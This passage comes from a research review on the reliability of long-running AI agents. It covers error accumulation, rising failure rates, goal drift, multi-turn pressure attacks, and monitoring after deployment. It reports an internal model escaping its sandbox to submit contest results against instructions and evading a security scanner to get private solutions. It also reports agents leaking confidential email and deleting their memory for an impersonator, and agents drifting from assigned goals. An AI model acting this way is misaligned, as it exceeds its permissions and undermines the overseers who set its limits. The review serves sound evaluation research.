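Other evidence on review is mixed. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code, with fewer human review comments per line. But *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), studies often reach opposite results from the same dataset, AIDev, depending on which agents and projects they include. The 400 reviewers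 also come from that dataset. Studies have measured a decline in commenting, but its cause and how widely it applies remain uncertain.

Companies could rotate reviewers or take a second look when someone has approved a long run of changes. Bodkin and colleagues propose a stricter remedy, in which independent auditors ask the people responsible for a piece of work to explain it without help from AI. If those people can't explain it, its development stops until they can.

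### Do organisations correct errors fast enough?

All these mechanisms depend on errors persisting, but organisations also correct them. Accountants reconcile records, engineers fix bugs and administrators withdraw old permissions. Errors accumulate only while new ones appear faster than people remove them.

Suppose staff in the invented example find and fix a fixed share c of the existing errors each day. The breeding rate g in the formula then becomes g − c. If c is 5%, there are about eight errors after 90 days, and the number never rises above ten. If c is 1%, there are about 50 after 90 days, and the growth keeps accelerating. Runaway growth therefore happens only if the correction rate is below the breeding rate. If errors don't breed at all, any steady correction rate limits their number, and at 5% a day the limit would be four.

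The data from Liu and colleagues partly support this objection. Only 22.7% of the issues they tracked were still present in the latest version of the project. Some of the others may have disappeared because someone deleted the code for another reason, and the tracking method was wrong about survival in roughly 15% of the cases the researchers checked by hand.

Older issues were about as likely to still be present as newer ones. About 21% of issues less than three months old remained, as did about 23% of those more than nine months old. If people fixed a constant share of the issues every day, far fewer of the older ones would be left. It looks as though people fix many issues soon and leave the rest alone, although the older and newer issues may differ in other ways. Issues that nobody ever fixes will accumulate as long as the agent keeps working, even if they are a minority and don't cause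 new ones.

Correction can also weaken over time. Suppose staff in the example fix 5% of errors a day for 90 days, come to trust the agent, and then fix only 1% a day. By day 180 the records contain about 100 errors, compared with about ten if staff had kept fixing 5% a day. Human attention may already be scarce where agents do the most work. According to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code*, people at Anthropic review roughly thirty summaries a week from the system that monitors its internal coding agents.

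Agents could do some of the correcting themselves, but not dependably. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that models do not reliably improve their own reasoning without outside information, and outside information can be wrong. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) describes tests in which people falsely told agents that correct work contained a mistake. In 35% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol admitted to the supposed mistake and damaged the work trying to fix it. In one case it changed an approved exchange rate from 0.92 to 0.88 because a user pasted in a line that appeared to come from a currency feed.

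A developer can measure how often an agent makes new errors, and can plant some errors to estimate how quickly they lead to others. The correction rate depends largely on the customer, so two companies could install the same agent on the same day, and after 90 days one might have eight errors in its records and the other 50.

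## Whether agents fail more often as a run goes on

An agent is more likely to fail somewhere in 1,000 steps than in ten. It may just have more chances to fail, with each step as risky as the one before. The risk per step may also rise as the run continues. Or the agent may make its decisive mistake early, and the damage may show only much later.

Many short runs can replace a long one only if the risk at each step stays constant throughout the run. The evidence in this section is about whether agents complete their tasks. Goal drift, in which an agent departs from the goal or limits it was given, is a separate problem.

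### A constant chance of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest model, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, with minutes measured by how long a human would need. Each agent then has a half-life, so one that completes half of all one-hour tasks will complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. Ord reasons that a long task is a chain of subtasks, and the agent has to succeed at all of them.

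In this model, the chance of completing a task that takes a human time t is

S(t) = 0.5^(t/T50)

Here T50 is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Setting S to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, T80:

T80/T50 = ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) ≈ 0.32

The 80% horizon should therefore be about a third of the 50% horizon for every agent. Ord checked this against METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data at the time. Its 80% horizon was 15 minutes and its 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

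Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, fits the half-life model much less well. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, its 50% horizon on METR's original task suite was 4 hours 49 minutes. The half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR reported 27 minutes. For 27-minute tasks, the model predicts 94% success, while METR's curve has 80%. The agent thus fails more often on short tasks than the model predicts, as if its hazard rate fell as tasks got longer.

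By February 2026, Ord had accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the hazard falls. A new analysis had fitted Weibull curves to METR's data and found a shape parameter k below 1, which means a falling hazard, for every AI model. The value was typically around 0.6 for AI models and about 0.37 for humans. Opus 4.5 still puzzled Ord because its k was similar to other models' despite the unusual gap between its two horizons.

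These curves are weak evidence about what happens within a run. METR fits a single two-parameter curve to all of a model's results and reads both horizons off it. As a METR researcher explained in January 2026, doing better on very hard tasks can therefore lower a model's 80% horizon, so the 27 minutes may partly reflect Opus 4.5's successes on long tasks. The estimates are also imprecise: the 95% confidence interval for the 50% horizon runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

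The more serious problem is that METR's curve compares success on half-hour tasks with success on different tasks that take five hours, so it doesn't show how likely an agent is to fail in the fifth hour of one task. Pooling easy and hard tasks can make a constant hazard seem to fall, as in the earlier example. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to the original proposal.

### Repeated runs of the same task

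Zhao proved that such curves cannot rule out a rising hazard, but learned more from tasks that METR had run several times. Two runs of a one-hour task expose an agent to two hours of risk. If the hazard is constant, the chance that both runs succeed should equal the chance of completing one two-hour task of similar difficulty. If both runs succeed more often than that, the hazard must be higher in the second hour of a long task than in the first.

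On METR's original suite, Zhao compared runs from different batches for five frontier models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Under Zhao's assumptions, the results for all five pointed to a rising hazard and ruled out a constant one. On the newer suite, the same was true of three of the five models with enough data. None of the main analyses gave clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model.

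The result depends on which tasks are included, though. When Zhao restricted the newer data to tasks with measured rather than estimated human times, none of the ten frontier models clearly showed a rising hazard. Zhao also suggests another interpretation, that a two-hour task may simply be more than twice as hard for an agent as a one-hour task. METR's data can't show which interpretation is right because they include no task at two different lengths.

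### Steps of equal difficulty

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem by making every step equally easy. They gave a model a dictionary of five-letter words, each with a number. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model had updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong.

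A model with a constant 99% chance of getting each step right would have a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9%, it would have the same chance of completing about 693. The researchers tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which answered without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first step, but even for the best, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the run went on, although the steps never got harder, which is direct evidence that the failure rate per step rose in this task.

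To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors. Some models did worse at turn 100 than at the start even when the history had no errors, which suggests that the length of the text was part of the problem. But the more errors the history contained, the worse the models did at turn 100. The researchers call this self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue a text will also continue a pattern of mistakes. Much larger models, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a clean history but still did worse after one with errors.

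Reasoning before answering removed the effect. Qwen3 models in thinking mode were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. A separate test measured how many of these additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 did 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and frontier agents now usually reason before they act. Self-conditioning in this form may therefore mostly affect older or cheaper models. However, the researchers noticed that the thinking models did not refer back to their earlier answers, which may be why those answers did no harm. An agent that edits files for three months cannot ignore its earlier work, because it has to build on it.

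The failure rate can also rise for some kinds of step and stay level for others. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, a small model running without reasoning, 400 records one after another. For each record, the model had to increase a counter, add two numbers, and say whether it had seen the record's code before. It made no counting errors in 8,000 steps, and its errors in addition and copying stayed roughly level. But its error rate for recognising repeated codes rose from about 0.2% per step in the first half of the run to 1.1% in the second.

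The extra errors were missed repeats of codes the model had last seen at least 150 records earlier, and false alarms about new codes. The model was no worse at spotting recent repeats. So the later steps were harder in one respect, because the model had more to remember. Similarly, the library agent might test its hundredth upgrade as well as its first, but be more likely to forget that it had already rejected that version.

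The counter also failed in some tests. It went wrong in all 20 runs when Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before every record. In another experiment, Serval planted a wrong count, and the model carried it forward in every run. Repeating the true count before each record corrected the model within two steps. A harness that stores such values and keeps supplying them could prevent some of these failures, if its stored values are correct.

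### Making realistic tasks longer

Real tasks seldom consist of identical steps. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) introduce HORIZON, a benchmark that lengthens realistic tasks in a controlled way. They define a task's length as the smallest number of actions that would complete it, so an agent's repeated attempts at the same step don't add to it. For example, finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 takes at least eight actions. They lengthened tasks by adding necessary steps, such as permission checks, or by joining several tasks together.

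One study collected more than 3,100 trajectories from GPT-5 variants and Claude 4 models, all from 2025, in four settings: websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. Success fell steeply as tasks got longer, but the length at which agents began to fail varied widely between settings. A robot agent could reliably move one block but fail completely when a task required three steps in sequence, while web agents coped with a similar number of steps.

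The causes of failure also changed, with bad plans and forgotten instructions becoming the main ones on longer tasks. One database agent, for example, deleted the backup before it had finished transferring the data. This change is some evidence that longer tasks bring new dangers, because the mix of causes should stay about the same if agents merely had more chances to make the same mistakes.

The experiment is weaker evidence that an agent becomes less reliable during a run. The longer tasks also contained more nested goals and conditions, which made them harder to plan from the first step. A late step may have failed because it came late or because the task was more complicated, and the experiment does not separate the two. A language model also assigned the causes of failure. It agreed well with human experts, but the researchers checked this on only 40 trajectories.

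### Early mistakes that surface late

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an agent that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent its question to someone else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was still expecting a reply. Anyone looking at the end of this run would see an agent stuck waiting, but the mistakes that caused the wait happened much earlier.

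The paper traces errors through 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The median error entered 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between an error and the visible failure was 67% of the run's length. In 72% of the runs, something contradicted the error before the task failed, but in 88% of those no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error.

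These figures probably exaggerate how early errors occur, because Claude annotated the runs under instructions to look for the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure. The runs were also short, with a median of 33 steps in one large group and nine in another, so in a typical run the "late" failures came at most a few dozen steps after the mistake. And because the sample contains only failures, it can't show whether the failure rate rises as a run goes on.

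*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* provides larger and better evidence, from 2,518 runs by agents built on Claude, GPT-5, Gemini and other models. Human annotators marked the first wrong step in each run. After a first mistake, agents completed the task in only 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never noticed the mistake. Coding agents often recovered without recognising their mistake, because their environment gave them plenty of feedback. Agents operating a computer were more likely to notice their mistakes but remained stuck.

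A step was also 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the step before it was wrong. This is consistent with self-conditioning, but wrong steps may also cluster because some tasks are hard throughout, or because an agent on the wrong path keeps following it. Sinha and colleagues could show cause and effect because they planted the errors themselves, whereas this comparison relies on errors the agents happened to make.

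Early mistakes can make the hazard of visible failure rise even if an agent makes new mistakes at a constant rate, as in the small model of lingering errors described earlier. We would therefore expect results like Zhao's from compounding mistakes, whether or not new decisions become less reliable.

That lets testers get around premise 3 for this kind of failure. They could measure how often agents make first mistakes, how often they recover and how long unrecovered mistakes take to surface, then use those rates to predict longer runs. But to measure those rates, someone has to find the mistakes. In the same study, six frontier models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, tried to locate the first wrong step. Even the best found it in only 26.8% of the coding runs and 32.3% of the computer-use runs. A much smaller model, trained on the human labels, did better. When it chose among several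 attempts by the same agent, success on one benchmark of computer tasks rose from 81.8% to 90.2%.

### Collapse in a simulated business

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested agents on a job that required simple decisions over months of simulated time. Each agent ran a vending machine, which meant ordering stock by email, refilling the machine, setting prices and paying a $2 daily fee. It started with $500 and was limited to 2,000 messages. The researchers ran each model five times, and most runs took five to ten hours.

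The best model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, with an average final net worth of $2,218. One person who tried the same job finished with $844. But Sonnet sold nothing in its worst run, and all the models had runs that went badly wrong. In Sonnet's shortest run, the agent decided that its business had failed and closed it. When the $2 fees continued, it reported them to the FBI as a cybercrime.

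Many of these collapses began with the same small mistake. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and on the morning of that date the agent acted as if the goods had arrived. It tried to restock the machine, received an error, and began trying to fix a problem that waiting a few hours would have solved. An agent can make this mistake with any order, including the first, so more orders mean more chances to fail. Sonnet's shortest run lasted only about 18 simulated days. The larger problem was that agents rarely recovered, although one Gemini 2.0 Flash agent eventually reread an old email, found that its stock had arrived and started selling again.

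A full context window does not explain the collapses well. The agents could see only the most recent 30,000 tokens of their history, plus any notes they looked up. Across nine models, the average day sales stopped correlated only weakly (0.17) with the average day this window filled. Nine averages are too few to rule out a link, but the timing also makes one less likely. On average, Sonnet stopped selling on day 102, well after its window filled on day 51, and Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped on day 8, before its window filled on day 32.

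Self-conditioning could still have contributed. Once an agent has announced that its business is dead, its own announcements make up much of what it reads next. Sinha and colleagues tested for this effect by editing agents' histories, a method Backlund and Petersson did not use.

Newer models do much better. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder version of the test that lasts a simulated year and includes suppliers who work against the agent. A slide from its developer, Andon Labs, published by AI Engineer (2026), shows final balances rising as newer models come out, by about $800 a month for Western models and $1,050 a month for Chinese ones. *AutoVend* (2026) describes a competitive version in which several agents have one machine each. In August 2026, Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* reported that Claude Opus 5 had finished a year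 of this competition with an average of $11,182, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3.

The balances are not directly comparable with those in the original test, but the best agents of 2026 can evidently keep a simple business going for a simulated year. In the original test, even Sonnet's sales stopped after 102 days on average. Long runs therefore do not inevitably end in collapse. It is harder to say how often they still do, because the slide leaves out unprofitable models and the main Vending-Bench 2 score is an average of five runs, which can be high even if one of them ends in bankruptcy.

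## Whether agents keep to their goals and limits in long runs

An agent can keep a business going for a simulated year and still break a rule it received on the first day. Suppose an engineer tells the library agent never to edit the payment system. The agent obeys for nine weeks, then edits the payment system in week ten to finish a difficult upgrade. The website still works, so the agent would pass a test that checks only whether the upgrade succeeded.

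### What goal drift is

Goal drift occurs when an agent departs during a run from the goal or limits it was given at the start. The edit in week ten could have other causes. The harness may have dropped the instruction from a summary, so that the agent no longer had it. The instruction may have been ambiguous because the engineer never said whether the payment system includes the design of the payment page. Or training may have left the model with a hidden goal that it had no opportunity to pursue until then.

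A tester can partly separate these explanations. An agent that can still state the rule has not lost it. If a fresh copy with the same rule and the same upgrade makes the same edit on its first day, the long run did not cause the edit, and an ambiguous rule or a hidden goal becomes a more likely explanation. In strict goal drift, the old copy breaks a rule that the fresh copy obeys, although both have the same clear instruction in their context. This comparison isn't conclusive, because a model with a hidden goal might behave differently in a fresh test for reasons unrelated to drift.

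### A fund manager with two goals

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured drift in a simulated investment fund. They used the system prompt, the agent's standing instructions, to tell it either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. At each step, which represented one quarter, the agent received new share prices and bought or sold stocks. Different stocks suited each goal, so every purchase showed which goal the agent was following.

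The main score compares two runs. Let φ be the share of the available money that the agent puts into stocks that suit its assigned goal. Then

Drift = φ(run without pressure) − φ(run with pressure)

If the agent invests 80% of its money correctly without pressure and 60% under pressure, the score is 0.2. The researchers counted negative results as zero and averaged over 20 pairs of runs. A second score measures drift through inaction by comparing the share of unsuitable stocks the agent still holds at the end with the same share in the run without pressure.

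Small scores on this scale are weak evidence of whether an agent tends to drift. An agent that invested ten percentage points too little in half of its runs and ten too much in the other half would score 0.05, although it had no tendency to drift. The main score also adds up the whole run, so an agent with the same budget every quarter that went wrong only in the last three of 30 quarters would score 0.1, even if it had abandoned its goal permanently.

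In one experiment, the agent was assigned one of two goals, profit or low emissions, and worked for 30 quarters. News articles and emails from investors pushed it towards the other goal, but never ordered it to change. All four models drifted from their assigned goal. When that goal was profit, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored above 0.9, while the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini scored between 0.5 and 0.6. When it was low emissions, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37.

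Most of this drift disappeared when the system prompt also included an instruction to treat the assigned goal as the agent's only goal and ignore the other one. Some of the original drift may therefore have come from a reasonable reading of an ambiguous instruction. A fund manager told to maximise profits might well think that the investors' wishes also count.

In a harder experiment, the agent was told to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size and then return to cutting emissions. It had to notice for itself when the fund reached that size. All the models drifted more after a longer profit phase, but the amount varied widely. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases never received a drift score above zero in 240 runs, and even after 64 quarters it drifted only slightly, through inaction.

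Agents generally drifted more through inaction than through action. Haiku, for example, bought the right stocks after the switch but increasingly failed to sell the wrong ones. A monitor that checks only for forbidden actions would miss this. The library agent would drift in the same way if it stopped using a temporary exception but never removed it.

### Agents that continue a pattern

A longer temporary phase causes more drift, but the amount of text after the original instruction can't explain most of the drift. Arike and colleagues tested this by replacing the temporary phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token, and drift was much lower in nearly every case.

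The researchers then kept the messages to the agent but replaced its replies with random strings. Agents drifted more when there were more of these replies, and models that had drifted more in the original experiment tended to drift more here too. The researchers conclude that agents continue the pattern of behaviour in their own history. This resembles the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found in arithmetic, where earlier mistakes made further mistakes more likely.

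The researchers acknowledge that the evidence is only suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. The test also measures something slightly different from drift towards a rival goal. An agent that copied the random strings would buy nothing, and the formula would give it the maximum score.

### Drift that passes from one model to another

By 2026, the original problem had largely disappeared in newer models. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B, under 30 quarters of pressure in the same simulation. Apart from minor fluctuations, none drifted. The study used an even more explicit prompt and scored the agent's position in each quarter, so an agent that corrected itself could return to zero.

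The researchers then let GPT-4o mini manage the fund for 30 quarters, in which it drifted from its goal, and had a newer model take over for ten more. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had both resisted the pressure from a clean start, continued the drift and generally made it worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did better when they reasoned before acting. They usually identified the right goal but struggled to carry it out. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

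In a version with a 32-quarter temporary goal, GPT-5.1 was the only model that consistently returned to zero drift within ten quarters. Most of the others invested new money correctly but kept the old stocks. In the earlier study, models that drifted more were also more likely to state the wrong goal when asked, but asking would not catch a model that states the right goal and keeps the old stocks.

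A deployed agent could inherit a history in the same way. If the company upgrades the model behind the library agent after two months, the new model starts with the old model's notes and may pick up its bad habits.

This supports premise 2, because the drift depends on accumulated history. But it suggests a way around premise 3, because the tester did not have to wait for the new model to drift. Ten quarters were enough once the model had the drifted history. It is difficult, however, to find histories like those that real agents will accumulate. The 30-quarter handover used only one drifted run from GPT-4o mini, so another history might have produced a different ranking.

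An even quicker test worked less well and did not predict whether a model would keep to its goal after a drifted history. Menon and colleagues gave each model one goal in the system prompt and a contradictory one in the next message, to see which it would follow. Qwen3-235B was among the best at keeping to the system prompt but also among the most prone to inherit drift. The Gemini models usually followed the later message but often resisted drift.

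The results also depend on the task. In a simulated emergency room, the agent had to put insured patients first while messages and patient deaths pushed it to treat the sickest first. Nearly all the models went back to putting insured patients first after taking over a queue that had drifted from that rule. Sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio, and models may also have preferences about these particular goals, so the experiment can't show why recovery was easier.

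### Whether drift levels off

If each departure from the goal makes the next more likely, drift should keep growing. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that it levels off instead. They measured how far a model's probabilities for each next token differed from those of GPT-4.1, which served as an example of staying on task. They call this divergence D and describe its change from one turn to the next as

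D(next turn) = D(this turn) + pull + noise − effect of reminders

The pull depends on the current divergence, D. If the pull becomes negative when D is high, it reduces D, which then settles around a level where the upward and downward changes balance.

To estimate this level, the researchers fitted a straight line, a + bD, to the changes in divergence between turns, where D is the current divergence. The estimated level is where the line crosses zero, at −a/b. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small open model, a was 29.2 and b was −1.43, which gives a level of about 20.4. At a divergence of 25, the line predicts a fall of 6.6 by the next turn.

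These figures come from a task in which models rewrote a passage for eight turns. They had to produce three bullet points in an academic tone while receiving new requests for a more conversational style. In a second experiment, models played customers of a shop or an airline for about ten turns. Divergence stayed within a fairly narrow range in both experiments.

The fitted line is weak evidence for a force that would limit drift in a long run. If D varied randomly around a fixed level, a lower value would usually follow an unusually high one, and b would be about −1. The fitted values of b without reminders were between −0.96 and −1.43. Such a fit can also hide slow growth in D. A rise of 0.1 per turn would add only 0.7 over eight turns, far less than the typical scatter of about 4 for the larger LLaMA model. The same rise per wake-up would add 216 over the library agent's 2,160 wake-ups.

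One of the fits contradicts levelling off. For LLaMA-3.1-8B with reminders, b was −2.44, which would mean that a divergence one point above the supposed resting level falls to 1.44 points below it at the next turn, then rises to about two points above it, with the swings continuing to grow. More likely, eight turns are too few to fit the line reliably.

Reminding models of the goal had a modest effect. In the customer simulations, restating the goal at turns four and seven reduced average divergence by 6% to 12%. Another model's ratings of how well the customers kept to their goals rose from about 2.8 to 3.4 out of five. In the rewriting task, reminders lowered the estimated resting level for the smaller LLaMA model from 20.4 to 17.6, but raised it for the larger one from 14.8 to 15.7.

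The handovers in the trading simulation come closer to settling the question, because the same model started once without drift and once with a lot of it. If drift had a single resting level, both runs should eventually reach it. GPT-5.1 did return to zero after starting with drift. Qwen3-235B stayed near zero when it started without drift but moved further from zero when it started with drift, as if it had two resting levels and its history determined which one it reached. Ten quarters are too few to rule out a later recovery.

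A better experiment would run the same task for 100, 1,000 and 10,000 steps from both starting points. It would also need a measure with no upper limit, because the trading scores cannot exceed 1 and must eventually level off even if the agent's losses keep growing.

Drift that levels off can still do a lot of harm. Suppose the library agent settles into breaking a rule at 2% of its wake-ups and never gets worse. Over 90 days, it will break the rule about 43 times, and some of the resulting changes may stay in the company's files.

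### Refusals that don't last

Agents can also abandon their limits because someone keeps asking. In *BLINDSPOT*, Asif, Amiri and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models as office assistants and in similar roles, with tools whose effects persisted. Most of the attacks came from a simulated user who adapted to the agent's replies. For example, the user might ask for a summary of a confidential report, then ask the agent to send it to an outside consultant. If the agent refused, the user might claim that a manager had already approved it. Conversations averaged 14.7 turns.

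| Model | Unsafe outcomes, one turn | Unsafe outcomes, full conversation | Runs that became unsafe after an initial refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 2% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 4% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 22% | 27% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12% | 41% | 47% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 18% | 58% | 60% |

The last column is a percentage of the runs in which the agent refused at first, and it is only approximate. For four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6, the number of failures after a refusal implies a higher total unsafe rate than the benchmark reports elsewhere, which would be impossible if both figures described the same runs.

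A one-turn test would miss most of these failures. GPT-4o's unsafe rate was 5% with one turn, 11% with four, 17% with eight and 22% in full conversations. This rise doesn't show that agents become weaker as the conversation continues. Each extra turn added about two percentage points at first and less than one by the end, so the rate may have risen simply because the user had more attempts. The pattern is also hard to interpret because the simulated user had the number of turns in advance and could time its demands to fit.

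GPT-4o's unsafe rate fell from 22% to 11% when the simulated user couldn't see the agent's replies, and to 15% when the agent's actions had no lasting effects on files and permissions. A test made up of separate prompts would leave out both the user's reactions to the agent and the lasting effects of its actions.

Failures that look long-term can also begin early. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models through 1,072 scenarios of at most four turns each, with a simulated user applying pressure. The average unsafe rate was above 60% for long-horizon instability, a category in which small errors and inconsistent decisions compound as a task continues. The researchers examined 14 of these failures and found that the first unsafe step came in turn one or two in eight of them. The first unsafe step came equally early in eight of 13 failures involving objective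 drift, in which the agent gradually replaces its original goal.

These cases count against premise 2, since a short test found them. How often they occur is less certain, because a language model judged the episodes. In a check of 160 episodes, people agreed with the model's judgements 78% of the time and with one another only 80%.

### Limits that disappear in summaries

In the trading simulation, the assigned goal stayed in the agent's context throughout. Over weeks of work, compaction may remove the goal, as it removed the user's instructions in the incident described earlier. OpenAI has also found that its models retained instructions less well in long runs.

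A small chance of losing a rule at each compaction adds up if compaction happens often. Suppose the harness summarises the library agent's context once a day, and each summary has a 99% chance of keeping the rule about the payment system. If nothing restores a lost rule, the chance that it survives 90 days is 0.99^90, or about 40%. A tester who tried a single compaction would almost certainly see nothing wrong. Several hundred separate trials would probably reveal the problem, provided that the first summary is as likely to lose the rule as the ninetieth. The ninetieth may be more likely to lose it, because it builds on many earlier summaries.

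A harness can prevent this kind of loss by storing the limits separately and adding them to the context after every compaction. That would not necessarily stop drift, since several models in the handover experiments knew the right goal and still failed to follow it fully.

A summary could also keep the rule but pass on the drift. For example, it might include the rule that the payment system is off limits, but also record that the agent edited the system twice last week and nobody complained. The agent would then start its next stretch of work with a precedent for breaking the rule. Menon and colleagues handed over full histories, so their results don't show how much drift a summary would pass on. A tester could measure this by giving one group of fresh agents the full history, another the summary and a third only the rule.

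Developers can enforce the most important limits without relying on the agent's memory. Jia and colleagues suggest building controls into the tools, such as a stop order that disables the tools until a person clears it. If the library agent's account has no access to the payment system, the agent can't do damage there even if it forgets a rule.

### How long the runs were

Most of these experiments were very short compared with weeks of work. The rewriting task lasted eight turns, and Asif and colleagues' conversations averaged fewer than 15. Jia and colleagues allowed four turns in their main test and ten in a smaller one with 180 scenarios.

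The longest of these runs, by Arike and colleagues, had 64 quarters of the temporary goal followed by ten more quarters. They covered 18.5 years of simulated time but only a little over 100,000 tokens of text. The library agent wakes up 74 times in about three days. Vending-Bench runs were far longer, at more than 20 million tokens according to Menon and colleagues, but they were scored mainly on the agent's wealth, so they offer little evidence about whether a successful agent kept to its limits.

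## Behaviour that appeared in use after tests had missed it

Suppose the library agent passes every test, then in week six tries to get round a firewall that has blocked one of its downloads. The tests may have missed this behaviour because every download in them worked, which would make them too artificial but not necessarily too short. A 90-day test in which every download worked would have missed it too, while a ten-minute test with one blocked download might have found it.

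Real use brings obstacles that nobody planned and people who want something from the agent. The model may also be more persistent than the models the tests were designed for. To judge whether the length of a run caused a failure, we can ask, as with goal drift, whether a fresh copy of the agent in the same situation would fail just as quickly.

### OpenAI's model for very long runs

In spring 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. The company had designed the model to work alone for very long periods and allowed limited, monitored internal use. In July, OpenAI reported that the model had behaved in unwanted ways that existing evaluations had not captured, and that it had paused access.

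One of its two main examples involves the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI's model found a significant improvement. It had been told to post the result only on Slack, the company's internal chat, but the contest's rules ask entrants to submit on GitHub, and the model followed those rules. To do so, it had to escape its sandbox, the closed environment that was supposed to block outside access, and it took about an hour to find a weakness. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen it, and six later record entries cited it.

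Run length explains little here, because an hour is no longer than many ordinary tests and the escape happened during an internal evaluation. Earlier models gave up on the GitHub submission when they faced the same obstacle, so the new model's persistence is a better explanation. A tester could look for that persistence by giving a fresh copy of the model a task with a blocked path and an hour to work on it.

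In the other example, the model was working on a problem that other systems had already solved, and it tried to retrieve their private solutions. A security scanner blocked the first attempt, so the model found a way past it. The model was open about this in its comments to the user and in its reasoning. OpenAI concludes that each step can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to something nobody would approve. This supports judging many steps together, but we can't tell from it whether the sequence took minutes or days.

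The best evidence that the length of a run affects behaviour is the finding that OpenAI's models remembered instructions less well in long runs. A fresh copy would not have this problem. But OpenAI published no figures for it, so we can't tell how long a run had to be before the problem appeared or how much of the unwanted behaviour it explains.

### What OpenAI changed before restoring access

OpenAI turned the failures it saw into new tests and found that a model that scored better on these tests also behaved more safely in use. It trained the model to remember instructions for longer, which kept it aligned through longer runs. It also built a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory for signs that the agent is getting round a user's limits or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

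To check these safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI rated all the ones they missed as low severity. One missed action was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on that machine. It did no damage only because it timed out, so another judge might have rated it as more serious.

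OpenAI then restored limited access. All of this evidence comes from the company, and it doesn't include the number of sessions, their length or how often the model misbehaved. Outsiders also can't check whether the original evaluations were too short or just lacked the right obstacles.

The new tests are the kind of quick test that Ibrahim and colleagues had in mind. They count against premise 4 for failures that someone has already seen, but OpenAI needed to see real use to learn what to test for.

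### Six agents and twenty researchers

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six agents around the clock. Each had an email account, lasting memory and very broad control over its own virtual machine. Four agents used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks in February 2026, twenty AI researchers interacted with them by email and on Discord, and many tried to make them misbehave.

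*Conversable Complexity* (2026) describes one study as being about agents that interact "over long time scales", but the individual failures in that study happened much faster. One researcher, who was not the agent's owner, claimed to be in a hurry and obtained a list of 124 emails, then the full text of nine. Another brought down a mail server with about ten large attachments. A third impersonated the owner on Discord. The agent noticed this in their existing channel but not in a new private one, where it had no record of its earlier suspicions. It then deleted its own memory files at the impersonator's request. A test shorter than two weeks could find this last failure if it included two separate conversations.

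Shapira and colleagues told two agents to keep responding to each other's messages. The February version of their paper reported that the exchange had gone on for at least nine days. The later version says it lasted about one hour, after which the agents stopped the scheduled jobs that kept it going. Citing the nine days as evidence of a slow failure therefore relies on a figure the researchers have replaced.

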